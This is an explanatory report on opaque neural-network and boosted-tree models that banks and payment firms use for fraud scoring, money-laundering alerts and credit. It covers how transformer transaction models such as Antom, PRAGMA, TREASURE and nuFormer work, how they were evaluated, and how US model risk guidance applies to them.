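# Opaque neural networks in financial transactions: how they are used, checked and held to account

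## What opaque transaction models are and where they are used

Banks, card networks and payment firms use statistical models to score payments for fraud, flag suspected money laundering and decide who gets credit. Some of these models are neural networks, which turn inputs into an output through thousands to billions of small calculations. A model is opaque when a person cannot trace its outputs to reasons because the model is too complex, its owner keeps it secret, or both.

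When a fraud model blocks a card payment, it can be hard to find out why. Suppose a customer tries to buy a wedding ring, and the bank that issued the card declines the payment in a fraction of a second. The jeweller sees only the refusal on the terminal. Someone in the bank's call centre may see that the fraud system stopped the payment. A fraud analyst can look up the model's score, say 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, and knows that the bank declines everything above 0.90. The data scientist who built the model can print every input and calculation that led to 0.91, but most people would still not find a reason in the printout. If the bank bought the model from another company, perhaps nobody at the bank can produce even the printout.

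The case is invented, but Flinter (2026), an engineer at Mastercard, describes the same problem in *Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model*. He writes that very expensive, very infrequent purchases, such as wedding rings, tend to trigger the company's current models and cause many false alarms.

### Rule lists, scorecards, trees and networks

The oldest way to automate such a decision is a list of rules, such as declining any payment above £1,000 from a country where the customer has never shopped. A scorecard is a little more flexible. It might give a payment 40 points if the amount is five times the customer's usual spending, 30 if the shop is new to the customer and 25 if the hour is unusual, with the bank declining payments that reach 80. A ring that costs five times the customer's usual spending would score 70 and be approved if bought from a new shop at three in the afternoon, but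 would score 95 and be declined if bought from a new online shop at three in the morning. Anyone with the scorecard can see that the hour made the difference. Rule lists and scorecards are called interpretable models because a person can follow how they work.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number, and a short one is easy to follow. With boosted decision trees, the training software builds hundreds of small trees one after another, fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. A person can read any one of these trees but cannot follow how hundreds of them combine to produce a result.

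A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function. With two inputs, a common form is

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ the weights, and b a constant. The next layer takes the values of h from many such units as its own inputs, and so on until the last layer gives the score. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. In the usual set-up for fraud, the developer supplies past payments with a label, fraudulent or honest, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the errors shrink.

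The "max" in the formula is a large part of the reason the network is hard to read. While the sum inside the brackets is below zero, the unit gives zero, and a small change in the payment amount has no effect through that unit. Once other inputs push the sum above zero, the amount starts to count. The effect of the amount therefore depends on the shop, the hour and the other inputs, whereas an item worth 40 points on the scorecard always adds 40 points. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), argues that nobody can conclusively attribute a deep network's output to particular combinations of inputs, because of this non-linearity and the number of parameters, which can exceed the number of data points.

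Models other than neural networks can also be opaque. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, found that boosted models, which typically combine many decision trees, made up 32% of reported uses of AI. Transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, came second with 10%. A validator in a British bank is therefore at least as likely to face a boosted model as a deep network. A model's size also affects how readable it is. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can take in only about seven rules or nodes, so a supposedly readable decision tree is not readable in practice if it has four hundred branches.

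### Scores and thresholds

A model gives each case a number, called its score, and the firm acts on cases that score above a cut-off, called the threshold. People at the firm choose the threshold by weighing one kind of error against another.

Suppose a bank processes a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent (the figures are made up, but fraud is rare in real data too). At one threshold, the bank stops 2,000 payments, of which 600 are fraudulent and 1,400 are honest. Its recall, the share of all frauds that it catches, is 60%, and its precision, the share of stopped payments that are fraudulent, is 30%. If the bank lowers the threshold and stops 5,000 payments, it might catch 750 frauds. Recall then rises to 75% and precision falls to 15%. The bank catches 150 more frauds, but it also stops 4,250 honest payments, 2,850 more than before. Many firms set an intervention budget in advance,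 which is the fraction of transactions they are willing to stop or challenge. In this example, lowering the threshold raises that fraction from 0.2% to 0.5%.

Explaining why a bank declined a payment means explaining both why the model scored it 0.91 and why the bank set its cutoff at 0.90. The score may have no explanation that a person can understand, but the bank should always be able to explain the cutoff, however complex the model is, because somebody chose it.

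### Complexity, secrecy and purchase

The data scientist's printout shows everything, but it is too complex for a person to understand. Disclosure does not solve this problem. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that even when a developer publishes the weights of a large language model, outsiders find it hard to assess how the model will behave.

Secrecy can make even a simple model opaque. A bank has good reason not to publish its fraud scorecard, because thieves could use it to keep their transactions below the score that gets flagged. To the customer, a secret ten-line scorecard is then as opaque as a neural network. Disclosing the scorecard solves this problem, at least for an auditor or supervisor who can keep it confidential.

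When a bank buys a model from a vendor, the vendor may refuse, for commercial reasons, to explain how the model works or what data went into it. The bank must still answer for decisions made with the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that such refusals hinder the independent validation that some jurisdictions require.

Survey evidence suggests that much of the opacity arises because firms buy AI systems from vendors. In 2024, 46% of the firms that used AI or planned to told the Bank of England that they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used, while 34% claimed complete understanding. The Bank attributed the partial understanding largely to third-party models. Its next survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), asked about understanding in a different way, so the two sets of figures cannot be used to show a trend. According to the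 law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for third-party systems. Vendors supplied 39% of all reported systems and 53% of those that firms rated as highly material. For the highly material systems that vendors supplied, 81% of firms relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract, according to the legal directory Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

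The 77% figure is also somewhat doubtful because firms assessed themselves, and a team can know its network's design and data thoroughly without being able to explain why one payment scored 0.91. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants conceded that the traditional emphasis on how inputs map to outputs was not tenable or fully effective for increasingly complex models. They wanted risk management to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes.

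### Explainability and interpretability

Explainability and interpretability are often confused in this field. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which a person can get an explanation of a model's output, such as why it recommended accepting an application. They define interpretability as the extent to which a person can understand the model's inner workings, or how it arrived at the answer. By these definitions, an interpretable model is always explainable, but an explainable model is not always interpretable, because a separate method can produce some account of an output afterwards without revealing how the model works. Both are matters of degree, so a supervisor may reasonably conclude that a model is explainable "to a certain extent". How much is enough depends on the use and on who is asking.

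Other institutions define explainability and interpretability differently. NIST, the US standards institute, reverses the BIS definitions, so that explainability answers "how" and interpretability answers "why". US banking agencies define explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", which seems much closer to the BIS definition of interpretability. A bank should find out which definition its regulator uses before promising it an "explainable" model.

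### What firms use the models for

*Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) identifies three main uses of AI among banks and insurers: customer chatbots, fraud detection (including work against money laundering), and the underwriting of credit and insurance. The table lists the uses relevant to transactions. "Live" means that firms already use AI for the job, but not necessarily a neural network. The Bank of England counted model types across all uses combined, so its figures don't show which types firms use for each job.

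| Use | Output | Who acts on it | What an error costs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | A score for each payment | The card issuer's software; an analyst in doubtful cases | The stolen sum, or a lost sale and a stranded customer | Live |
| Money-laundering monitoring | An alert on a customer or a pattern of payments | An investigator, who may report it to the authorities | Criminal money gets through and the bank risks a penalty, or staff waste hours and an honest customer loses access to an account | Live |
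| Credit | An estimated probability of default | The lender's software or an underwriter | A bad loan, or a refusal to someone who would have repaid | Live |
| Payment routing | An estimate of which path is cheapest or likeliest to succeed | The payment processor's software | A failed payment or a higher fee | Unconfirmed |
| Product and investment recommendation | A ranked list of products or trades | The customer or an adviser | An unsuitable product or a loss | Announced by Mastercard for loyalty and personalisation |

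The evidence that firms use these models is strongest for card fraud. A third of the firms in the 2024 survey already used AI to detect fraud, and another 31% expected to within three years. Flinter writes that Mastercard has to build, train and maintain thousands of AI models to run its network, each for a different market, use or customer. Its data scientists prepare the inputs for its security models by hand, for example by adding a signal for a spike in someone's purchases.

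Mastercard's newer project is a transaction foundation model, a large network trained on billions of anonymised payments. The company plans to adapt it to many tasks, but it was still in testing as of March 2026. Flinter reports that the model outperforms standard techniques and is better at recognising legitimate ring purchases, but he gives no figures, and the claim comes from the company that built the model. He also hopes it will improve loyalty schemes, personalisation and portfolio tools.

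Crisanto and colleagues describe growing use of AI to score credit applicants and value collateral, and the EU's AI Act classes credit underwriting as high-risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention that Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate the capital it must hold against credit risk, a use with even higher stakes for the bank. US supervisors evidently believe that banks also use AI in compliance. CNA reported in June 2026, citing three unnamed sources, that examiners had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening.

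Payment routing is not among Crisanto and colleagues' three main uses or in Flinter's plans, and we cannot tell from either source how common it is. Agents, which are language-model systems that take actions themselves, are still rare in financial transactions. Lewis Silkin reports that fewer than 10% of respondents in 2026 expected to have agents approving customer outcomes, executing trades or initiating payments, even counting planned deployments.

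### How widespread they are

In the UK surveys, the share of firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026. But the 2024 figure is based on 118 firms and the 2026 figure on 196, and the questions changed between those two surveys. Most of the detailed 2026 findings, as Legal 500 warns, come from the 105 firms that answered the full survey, so they describe those firms and not the whole sector.

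Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on which firms are sampled. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a government survey from early 2025 that put adoption among financial and real estate firms at 21%, less than a third of the rate the Bank and the FCA had found a few months earlier. The government's sample included property firms, and firm size also affects the estimate because larger firms adopt AI far more often than small ones. Use is uneven even among the Bank's respondents, the top ten of which accounted for 62% of all highly material systems in 2026, according to Lewis Silkin.

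None of these percentages measures opaque transaction models specifically. Generative AI made up 56% of reported systems in 2026, and operations and IT had the most deployments. Similar caution applies to a research institute's survey in Hong Kong. *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* (Zhou, 2026) reports that 90% of financial firms in the survey used or planned to use generative AI. Only 13% were using agents, while over 70% were interested in using them for compliance in the next three to five years.

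Counts of AI systems also don't show how many transactions each one handles. In 2024 firms described only 2% of their uses of AI as fully autonomous, but a fraud model that declines cards without human involvement counts as one use, even though it may handle millions of payments a day.

### Who oversees them

The developer builds the model, chooses its data and writes down its assumptions and limits. The validator, an expert who took no part in building the model, checks whether it is sound and fit for its purpose. In most banks validators belong to the "second line", the risk function that checks the business. Participants in the Bank's roundtable disagreed about whether the second line was too cautious about AI. Most of the guidelines that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed expect internal audit to check that the firm follows its own rules for models, not to test the models again. The board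 and senior management are ultimately responsible.

The supervisor is a public authority outside the firm, such as the Federal Reserve or the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority. CNA's sources say that US examiners want to know whether a bank can shut a system down and who has the authority to do it. In October 2026, the FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before settling who governed them, so when risks emerged, no one had a clear way to challenge a decision (National Law Review, *AI in UK Financial Services*, 2026).

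Developers, validators and supervisors mostly want what Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call a global explanation, an account of how the model behaves in general. The affected customer, who has the least access to the model, wants a local explanation, which covers a single payment.

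## How a transaction model turns a payment into a decision

Explaining why a bank declined a payment requires knowing what happened between the shop's terminal and the decision. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the fuller accounts of this process. It describes a transaction foundation model with about 7 billion weights, of which about 1.7 billion are active for any one task. Ant International, a payments company whose Antom brand serves merchants in Asia and elsewhere, has used the model on live payments since June 2026.

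### One payment through the Antom model

An example from Ant's data shows what the model has to detect. Someone tries to pay a merchant by card and is refused. They try another card on the same device and are refused again. A third attempt, with a new card and a new device but from the same internet address, succeeds 120 seconds after the first. The new card and the new device may each look harmless, and the pattern appears only when the three attempts are compared.

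When a payment like the third attempt arrives, Ant's software starts by computing fields about the payment, fetching the past payments of the user, the card and the device (which takes 50 to 60 milliseconds), and looking up a stored summary of the user's links to other users. An analyst could read all of these inputs except the stored summary.

Next, the software turns each past payment into tokens, the small units that a transformer takes as input. Ant doesn't publish its exact format, but the digital bank Nubank does. In *Your Spending Needs Attention*, Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) split a payment into its direction, one of 21 amount bands, the month, the day, the weekday and fragments of the text description. A purchase might become "money out, band 14, March, 12th, Thursday" plus the shop's name. The exact amount is lost, but a person can still read the rest.

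The network then replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. In the larger of Nubank's two main models, each list has 1,024 numbers. Training sets these numbers, and no single one stands for the amount, the shop or anything else a person could name, so people can no longer read the payment data after this step, even though the network has not yet started to assess the payment.

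The later layers blend the lists. In a transformer, the new list for event i is a weighted sum

zᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢₙvₙ

where each v is a list computed from one event in the history, and the weights a add up to 1. The network works out the weights afresh for every history, from the lists themselves, so a small purchase can count for a lot after two refusals and for almost nothing in a quiet week. After several layers, each list holds a mixture of many events.

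Antom has three of these history readers, or encoders, one each for the user, the card and the device. A fourth encoder handles the fields of the current payment and lets them affect one another in the same way. A fifth works on a graph of users and the connections between them. It combines a user's account profile with information about their neighbours in the graph, so a customer with an ordinary history can still look risky because of their connections.

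Ant computes the graph embeddings in advance and looks up the latest one when a payment arrives. Anyone reproducing a score months later would therefore need the embedding used at the time, as well as the payment records.

A fusion stage then combines the embeddings. Each task, such as predicting fraud, has its own list of numbers that determines which parts of the history and payment embeddings the network uses. The network sends the result through only a few of its many specialised sub-networks, so most of the 7 billion weights are not used for any one task. It adds the graph embedding near the end and outputs a risk score.

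The process becomes partly readable again at the score, since a higher number means a riskier payment. A separate system then combines the score with the firm's hand-written rules and its intervention budget to make the decision. The whole process has to finish within 250 milliseconds. The model takes about 47 milliseconds on average, and 99% of requests finish within about 80.

A person can read the raw inputs and the rules, but between them only the score is readable. Visa's sales paper *Large transaction models (LTMs)* (2026) describes embeddings as the core output of the company's new models, where older ones give a score and perhaps a reason code. Visa also concedes that boosted trees are easier to interpret.

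Embeddings have some structure that people can recognise. Han and colleagues plotted the embeddings of 2,880 payment histories and found a region of 374 that mostly showed evasion like the three attempts above. In that region, 95.6% of the retries they examined stayed with the same merchant, typically within about five minutes. Outside it, the figure was 70.7% and the typical gap was almost a day. An analyst can use a map like this to see what sort of history a customer has, but not to find out why one payment scored 0.91.

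A network can also produce output that is easier to read than an embedding. *CADENCE* (Wu and Huang, 2026) describes a small transformer built for Slope, a business lender. For each of a borrower's customers or suppliers, it gives the probability that the next payment will fall on each of the next 200 days, and the probability that no payment will arrive in that time. An underwriter can check these forecasts against what happens, but how the network reaches them is still opaque.

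### Training without labels

Fraud labels are scarce because somebody has to confirm each fraud. AlipayHK, Ant's Hong Kong business, had only 732 positive examples in one training set. But there are billions of unlabelled payments, and pretraining uses them by training the network to predict information already in the data.

The usual penalty for a wrong answer is

loss = −log p

where p is the probability that the network gave to the true answer. With natural logarithms, a network that gave the truth a 90% chance incurs a penalty of 0.11, and one that gave it 10% incurs 2.30. Training brings the total penalty down. Firms differ mainly in the question they set.

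Revolut, a British financial technology company, trains its network by masked reconstruction, which means hiding parts of a customer's history and having the network fill them in. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) hide individual tokens with 15% probability, whole events with 10%, and all the values of a given field with 10%. If the amount of a supermarket purchase is hidden, the network can use what came before and after it. The training data covered 24 billion events from 26 million users, and included app activity, trading and messages as well as payments.

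Visa's model predicts a card's next transaction, so it can only use earlier ones. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) used about 6 billion transactions from 30 million cardholders. The model predicts sixteen attributes of the next payment, including the merchant, country and amount. Visa has more than 150 million merchants, and calculating a probability for each would take too much memory. Instead, the model has to pick out the true merchant from among about a thousand others chosen at random. It also predicts two signals about the current payment, including whether the payment network will approve it.

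*TransactionGPT* (2025) describes a second Visa model, which predicts only four things about the next payment: the time until it happens, the amount, the merchant and the merchant's category. The model learns to detect anomalies from labelled cases at the same time, by minimising a weighted sum of the penalties for both tasks. TREASURE's training likewise gives priority to a flag for abnormal behaviour. Neither Visa model fully follows the usual scheme, in which a firm first trains on unlabelled data and adds the labels later. Nubank's model, nuFormer, follows it by first learning to predict the next token in a customer's history, much as a chatbot's network predicts the next piece of a word.

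Antom's history encoders learn by matching past activity to future activity. The network gets the first part of a user's, card's or device's history and has to pick the statistical summary of what came next from among summaries that belong to others. Ant chooses wrong answers with a similar overall level of activity so that the network can't do well just by telling busy cards from quiet ones. The graph encoder instead learns to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same user's connections and to reconstruct how many connections of each type the user has.

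It isn't clear which pretraining question works best. Han and colleagues compared their method with three others, using the same encoder, data and training budget, and theirs had the highest recall at a 0.5% budget in all three businesses they tested. But none of the other three methods was masked reconstruction or Visa's form of next-transaction prediction. They also compared complete models on synthetic card data from IBM, where Antom caught 83.22% of frauds at the 0.5% budget and PRAGMA caught 72.12%. At a 0.1% budget, PRAGMA was slightly ahead. Differences between complete models may have little to do with the pretraining question.

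### Fine-tuning on labelled cases

To get a fraud score from a network that predicts someone's next purchase, the firm fine-tunes the network on cases with known outcomes so that the score tracks fraud.

The cheapest option is to leave the pretrained network alone and fit a simple weighted sum to its embeddings. Ostroukhov and colleagues say this usually takes a couple of minutes. They get better results from low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights W in place and adds a small correction:

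W′ = W + BA

In Revolut's medium-sized model, a typical square block of weights is 512 by 512, or 262,144 numbers. If B is 512 by 8 and A is 8 by 512, storing the correction takes only 8,192 numbers, about 3% as many. Revolut can then keep one large shared network and a small correction for each task.

Ant changes more of the network. It updates the history encoders, trains the payment-field encoder and the fusion stage on labelled data, and freezes the graph encoder. Ant has also adapted the model to payment routing, where Han and colleagues report a 2.16% relative improvement in the payment success rate over the routing model Ant already used.

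A score's meaning depends on the label used to train the model. Nubank's label records whether a customer was 65 days late with a payment six months after the scoring date. A model trained on that label estimates the chance of that event, so a validator shouldn't read its score as a general measure of whether someone is good with money.

The main practical benefit of pretraining is that the firm needs fewer labels. In AlipayHK's data, the pretrained model caught 27.75% of the bad payments at a 0.5% budget after fine-tuning on a tenth of the labels. The same network without pretraining caught 10.41% with all of them. The evidence from a large online marketplace is weaker. The pretrained model reached 8.33% with a quarter of the labels, and the network without pretraining reached 7.81% with all of them. The 7.81% figure varied by about 1.8 points between training runs, so the pretrained model's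 lead could easily be chance.

### What a 0.5% budget catches

Antom has the best-designed test of these models, because Ant ran the test on live traffic and assigned payments at random. The evaluation ran from 8 June to 14 October 2026 and covered 30% of the platform's transactions, which Ant split among Antom, a periodically refitted set of boosted trees, and an older neural network. All three worked under the same business policies and intervention budget of 0.5%.

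Until 2 August, the models scored payments without intervening. If they had blocked a payment, Ant could not have learned whether it was fraudulent. Ant later checked what share of the confirmed bad payments fell within each model's top 0.5% of scores. The share was 29.79% for Antom, 16.52% for the older network and 7.39% for the trees.

Ant doesn't publish its real fraud rate, so suppose that 1,000 out of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent. A 0.5% budget lets the firm stop or challenge 5,000 payments.

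| | Antom | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 298 | 74 |
| Frauds missed | 702 | 926 |
| Honest payments stopped or challenged | 4,702 | 4,926 |
| Precision | 6.0% | 1.5% |

Antom catches four times as many frauds for the same number of interventions. Even so, about 94 of every 100 payments it stops are legitimate. Much of this comes from the budget, which is five times the number of frauds. A perfect model that used all of it would still stop 4,000 honest payments. In general,

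precision = recall × fraud rate ÷ budget

so if fraud were twice as common and recall stayed the same, Antom's precision would double to about 12%.

From 3 August, each model's scores were used in real decisions. Ant compared chargeback rates, meaning the value of payments reversed after a dispute as a share of the value of successful payments. Antom's rate was 28.28% lower than the trees' rate. The mix of models shifted briefly during the test, and when Ant weighted each date equally across the three groups, the reduction was 26.09%.

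The new model has four times the recall but cuts chargebacks by only about a quarter because, as the table shows, both models miss most of the fraud. If every fraud cost the same, reducing missed frauds from 926 to 702 would cut losses by 24%, close to what Ant found. This rough agreement between the two stages makes the result more believable. A fair part of the improvement doesn't depend on the new model, since the older neural network's chargeback rate was already 12.66% below that of the trees.

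For their larger headline figure, Han and colleagues report that Antom cut the overall loss rate by 37.88% in a four-month experiment. That rate counts losses after the firm has recovered money through disputes, but this explains little of the gap between the figures, because the chargeback rate in the same comparison fell by almost as much, 37.74%. The appendix shows a more important difference in coverage, since the 28.28% covers card payments on the Antom platform, while the 37.88% pools several of Ant's payment businesses.

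The paper doesn't specify whether the pooled figure includes the eight weeks in which the models took no action on Antom's card traffic. If it does, those weeks should have pulled the figure towards zero, and the other businesses would need much larger reductions to offset them. The pooled figure also lacks the adjustment for dates. The better estimate for card payments is therefore 26% to 28%.

Even that estimate has no published margin of error. The records also stop on 25 October, so a customer who paid on the last day of the test had only eleven days to dispute the payment. The same cut-off applied to all three models, so it is less of a problem for comparing them than for measuring the level of losses. A bank would still have to decide whether a reduction of this size justifies using a model that nobody can interpret.

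### Results at other firms

Most of the other evidence comes from offline tests, in which a firm runs the new model on past data and compares it with an existing one.

| Model and source | Task | Compared with | Reported change | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAGMA, Ostroukhov and colleagues | Fraud | Revolut's own fraud model | Precision +16.7%, recall +64.7% | Offline |
| PRAGMA | Credit default | Revolut's own credit model | PR-AUC +130.2%, ROC-AUC +12.4% | Offline |
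| PRAGMA | Money laundering | Revolut's production model | F0.5 −47.1% | Offline |
| TREASURE, Yeh and colleagues | Abnormal behaviour | Visa's deployed system | +111% on an undisclosed metric | Offline |
| TransactionGPT, *TransactionGPT* | Anomalies | Visa's production model | +22.5% on an undisclosed metric | Offline |
| nuFormer, Braithwaite and colleagues | Credit default | LightGBM, a boosted-tree model | ROC-AUC +1.25% | Offline, then live |

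ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. PR-AUC summarises precision across all levels of recall, which makes it more sensitive when bad cases are rare. Revolut gives all the changes in relative terms because it considers the absolute figures commercially sensitive. A PR-AUC that rises from 0.05 to 0.115 and one that rises from 0.30 to 0.69 have both improved by 130%, but a lender would view them very differently.

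PRAGMA's failure on money laundering is probably the most informative result in the table. Ostroukhov and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop in F0.5, a score that combines precision and recall but gives more weight to precision. One is that Revolut already had enough labelled cases to train a good specialised model. The other is that PRAGMA processes each customer's history in isolation. Launderers may pass money through a chain of accounts that each look ordinary, and the production model has inputs that describe the links between them.

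The comparison was a little unfair to PRAGMA, because Revolut only fitted a simple formula to its embeddings for this task but used low-rank adaptation for the fraud and credit results in the table. Fine-tuning might close some of the gap, but the network still wouldn't receive any links. Antom's model gets them from a graph encoder, and removing the graph cut its recall from 10.08% to 5.53% in an offline test on card fraud. This suggests that links are useful, though it doesn't show that Antom would catch money launderers in practice.

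Recall also depends heavily on the data. At the same 0.5% budget, Han and colleagues report recall of 10.08% on this offline sample, 29.79% on live traffic and 83.22% on IBM's synthetic payments. A buyer who saw only the synthetic figure would greatly overestimate the model's recall on live traffic.

Most of TREASURE's 111% gain didn't depend on having one model for many purposes, because a version that Yeh and colleagues trained for abnormal behaviour alone already beat the deployed system by 96%. They describe the company as still "working toward full production deployment". Visa's sales paper claims that a trial model caught more than five times as much fraud by value as a production boosted-tree model at the same rate of false alarms, but those results are labelled illustrative in a footnote.

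Nubank's improvement is much smaller than these, but it may still be important. An old ROC-AUC of 0.800, for example, would rise to 0.810. Braithwaite and colleagues say this is three times the gain from a typical successful model update. nuFormer now informs credit decisions for all customers in one of the bank's markets, more than 100 million people. It runs as a daily batch, so it doesn't face Antom's time limit.

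There is less live evidence for nuFormer than its wide use suggests. Labels take six months to arrive, so Nubank couldn't run a randomised test of every version. The bank reports a 32% improvement in a proxy for long-term results but doesn't define the proxy precisely. Its offline tests can also be unreliable, because later corrections to transaction records can add information that wasn't available at the time. Nubank's checks found one such case, in which early repayments of buy-now-pay-later purchases had changed the timestamps of transactions.

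These models also haven't made hand-built inputs obsolete. Without its engineered features, TransactionGPT scored 87% to 90.5% below Visa's production model, depending on the version. A transformer that had the features but saw only one payment at a time beat the production model by 7.7%. At Nubank, a network with only the hand-built inputs did better than a transformer with only the transactions, and the two together did best. In Antom's offline test, however, payment histories on their own were far more useful than the table of fields. A firm would have to test which inputs work best on its own data. The choice affects explanation as well as accuracy, since an analyst can at least understand a feature such as average spending over the past month.

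All of these results come from the companies that built the models, and outsiders can check very little of them. Visa doesn't name the fields that TREASURE uses. Its researchers complain in *TransactionGPT* that Stripe, another payments company, has disclosed only "vague or incomplete information" about its model, but they withhold the full architecture and code of their own. Ant leaves out the detailed architecture, the training settings and how it built its datasets. Ant says it is committed to independent auditing and plans to share more with selected third parties.

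## Deciding whether an opaque model may be used

Before using an opaque model, a bank has to decide what the model may do and determine how much depends on it, which rules apply, and whether a readable model would work about as well.

### What the model decides and how much depends on it

A transaction foundation model can do many jobs, so a bank has to approve each one separately. Ant uses the same network for fraud and payment routing, and Mastercard hopes to use its model for loyalty schemes too. A bank can approve and later check a job described as "declines card payments that score above 0.90", but "understands customer behaviour" is too vague to approve or check.

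The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, suggests in its November 2026 framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence*, that a bank write down what a system is and isn't designed to do, which data it may use, and when a person must step in. *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mayer Brown, quotes the advice to state these limits "in terms that can be tested". Examiners may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable.

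Suppose a bank approves a network to rank fraud alerts for its analysts. A year later, an engineer connects the network's score to the payment system, which then uses it to decline payments automatically. The weights haven't changed, but the bank never approved this use. Analysts used to catch some of the false alarms, but now every false alarm blocks a legitimate customer's payment.

The main US guidance on models is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), from April 2026. It defines a model's materiality, or how much depends on it, by the model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's business decisions, which a bank can measure by portfolio size, for example. Purpose is a matter of judgement, and regulators generally see more risk in models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial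 risks.

A bank might use one network to decline card payments, flag possible money laundering and pick which offer to show in its app. The first two uses are clearly material. The third may not be. If it isn't, the bank might only need to list it, monitor its performance and notice if it becomes more important.

Materiality is separate from inherent risk, which rises with a model's complexity, its assumptions and problems in its data. The network is equally complex in all three uses, but a mistake in the app does almost no harm. The agencies also want banks to consider aggregate risk, including the risk from several models that rely on the same data or methods. This matters especially for foundation models, because a flaw in the pretraining data could weaken the fraud score and the laundering alerts at the same time. A bank that rated the two uses separately would miss the connection.

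Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that a model nobody can explain will probably get a high risk rating if a bank uses it for something important. That rating brings stricter requirements, many of which depend on somebody being able to explain the model.

### The 2026 US guidance

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly issued SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026, replacing their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. According to the OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency also withdrew its model risk handbook for examiners, its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

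For opaque models, the handbook is probably the biggest loss. It had updated the 2011 guidance to cover AI, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that its instructions to examiners included assessing whether a bank considered explainability in its risk ratings. SR 26-2 does not contain the word "explainability".

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and fixed rules that don't rest on such theories. A neural network or a set of boosted trees that estimates the chance of fraud fits this definition. A list of hand-written rules doesn't, so the system that turns a score into a decision may be only partly a model. The bank still has to look at both parts together, because the agencies warn that even an accurate model can be high-risk if the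 bank misuses it.

SR 26-2 keeps the idea of effective challenge, which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get the model changed. The experts need the knowledge to find problems, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the bank that people act on their findings. Someone validating a transformer, for example, needs to understand how the network works without taking the developer's word for it, and also needs the authority to delay its launch.

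Experts can challenge much about an opaque model without following its calculations. They can ask whether the fraud labels are reliable, whether the training data included information that was unavailable at the time of the transaction, and whether the bank compared the network with a decent alternative. They can also dispute the model's fraud threshold.

The 2026 guidance allows for this approach. Validators normally check that a model is conceptually sound, meaning that its design and assumptions make sense. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that examining a model's theory may be less practical for some models than "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". The guidance doesn't mention interpretability anywhere else, and the agencies don't specify which measures would count or how good they have to be.

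Benchmarking can show that a network catches more fraud than a scorecard, but not whether it does so for a reason that will last. For example, the network may have learned that one careless gang always buys from the same shop. Interpretability measures might reveal this, but many are post hoc explanations, which can be wrong. Using both methods gives a bank better evidence than using either alone, though the network remains opaque.

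SR 26-2 is not binding, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say they won't criticise a bank for failing to comply with it, but they add in a footnote that they may still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. If a bank skips validation and its new model wrongly blocks thousands of accounts, examiners could pursue the unsafe practice without mentioning the guidance.

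*Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that the non-binding label may not mean much. It cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, that the 2011 guidance was legally a rule. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking the same questions. That prediction may be wrong, but a bank would be unwise to cut its validation team because of one sentence in SR 26-2.

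### Is a pretrained fraud scorer "generative"?

SR 26-2 does not cover generative or agentic AI. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to work out suitable controls. They say the guidance does apply to other AI, but they do not define "generative" or "agentic".

This is a problem for transaction foundation models. Nubank pretrains its network much as developers train chatbots, but uses it to produce a single number, the estimated chance of default. Mastercard calls its foundation model "generative AI" in the title of Flinter's article, although it plans to use the model for tasks such as fraud detection.

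If the training method determines whether the guidance applies, Nubank's network is generative and falls outside it. Antom's history encoders, which learn by matching, would probably fall inside it, although both networks produce a risk score. Two banks could then use similar scores for the same purpose, but the guidance would cover only one bank's model because their developers chose different training methods.

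It makes more sense to classify the system by what it produces in use. The agencies define models as methods that produce quantitative estimates, and a fraud score is such an estimate. Validators can check the score against confirmed fraud, but a chatbot's essay is much harder to validate. On this reading, SR 26-2 covers a pretrained fraud scorer but not a language model that writes an investigator's report about the same payment.

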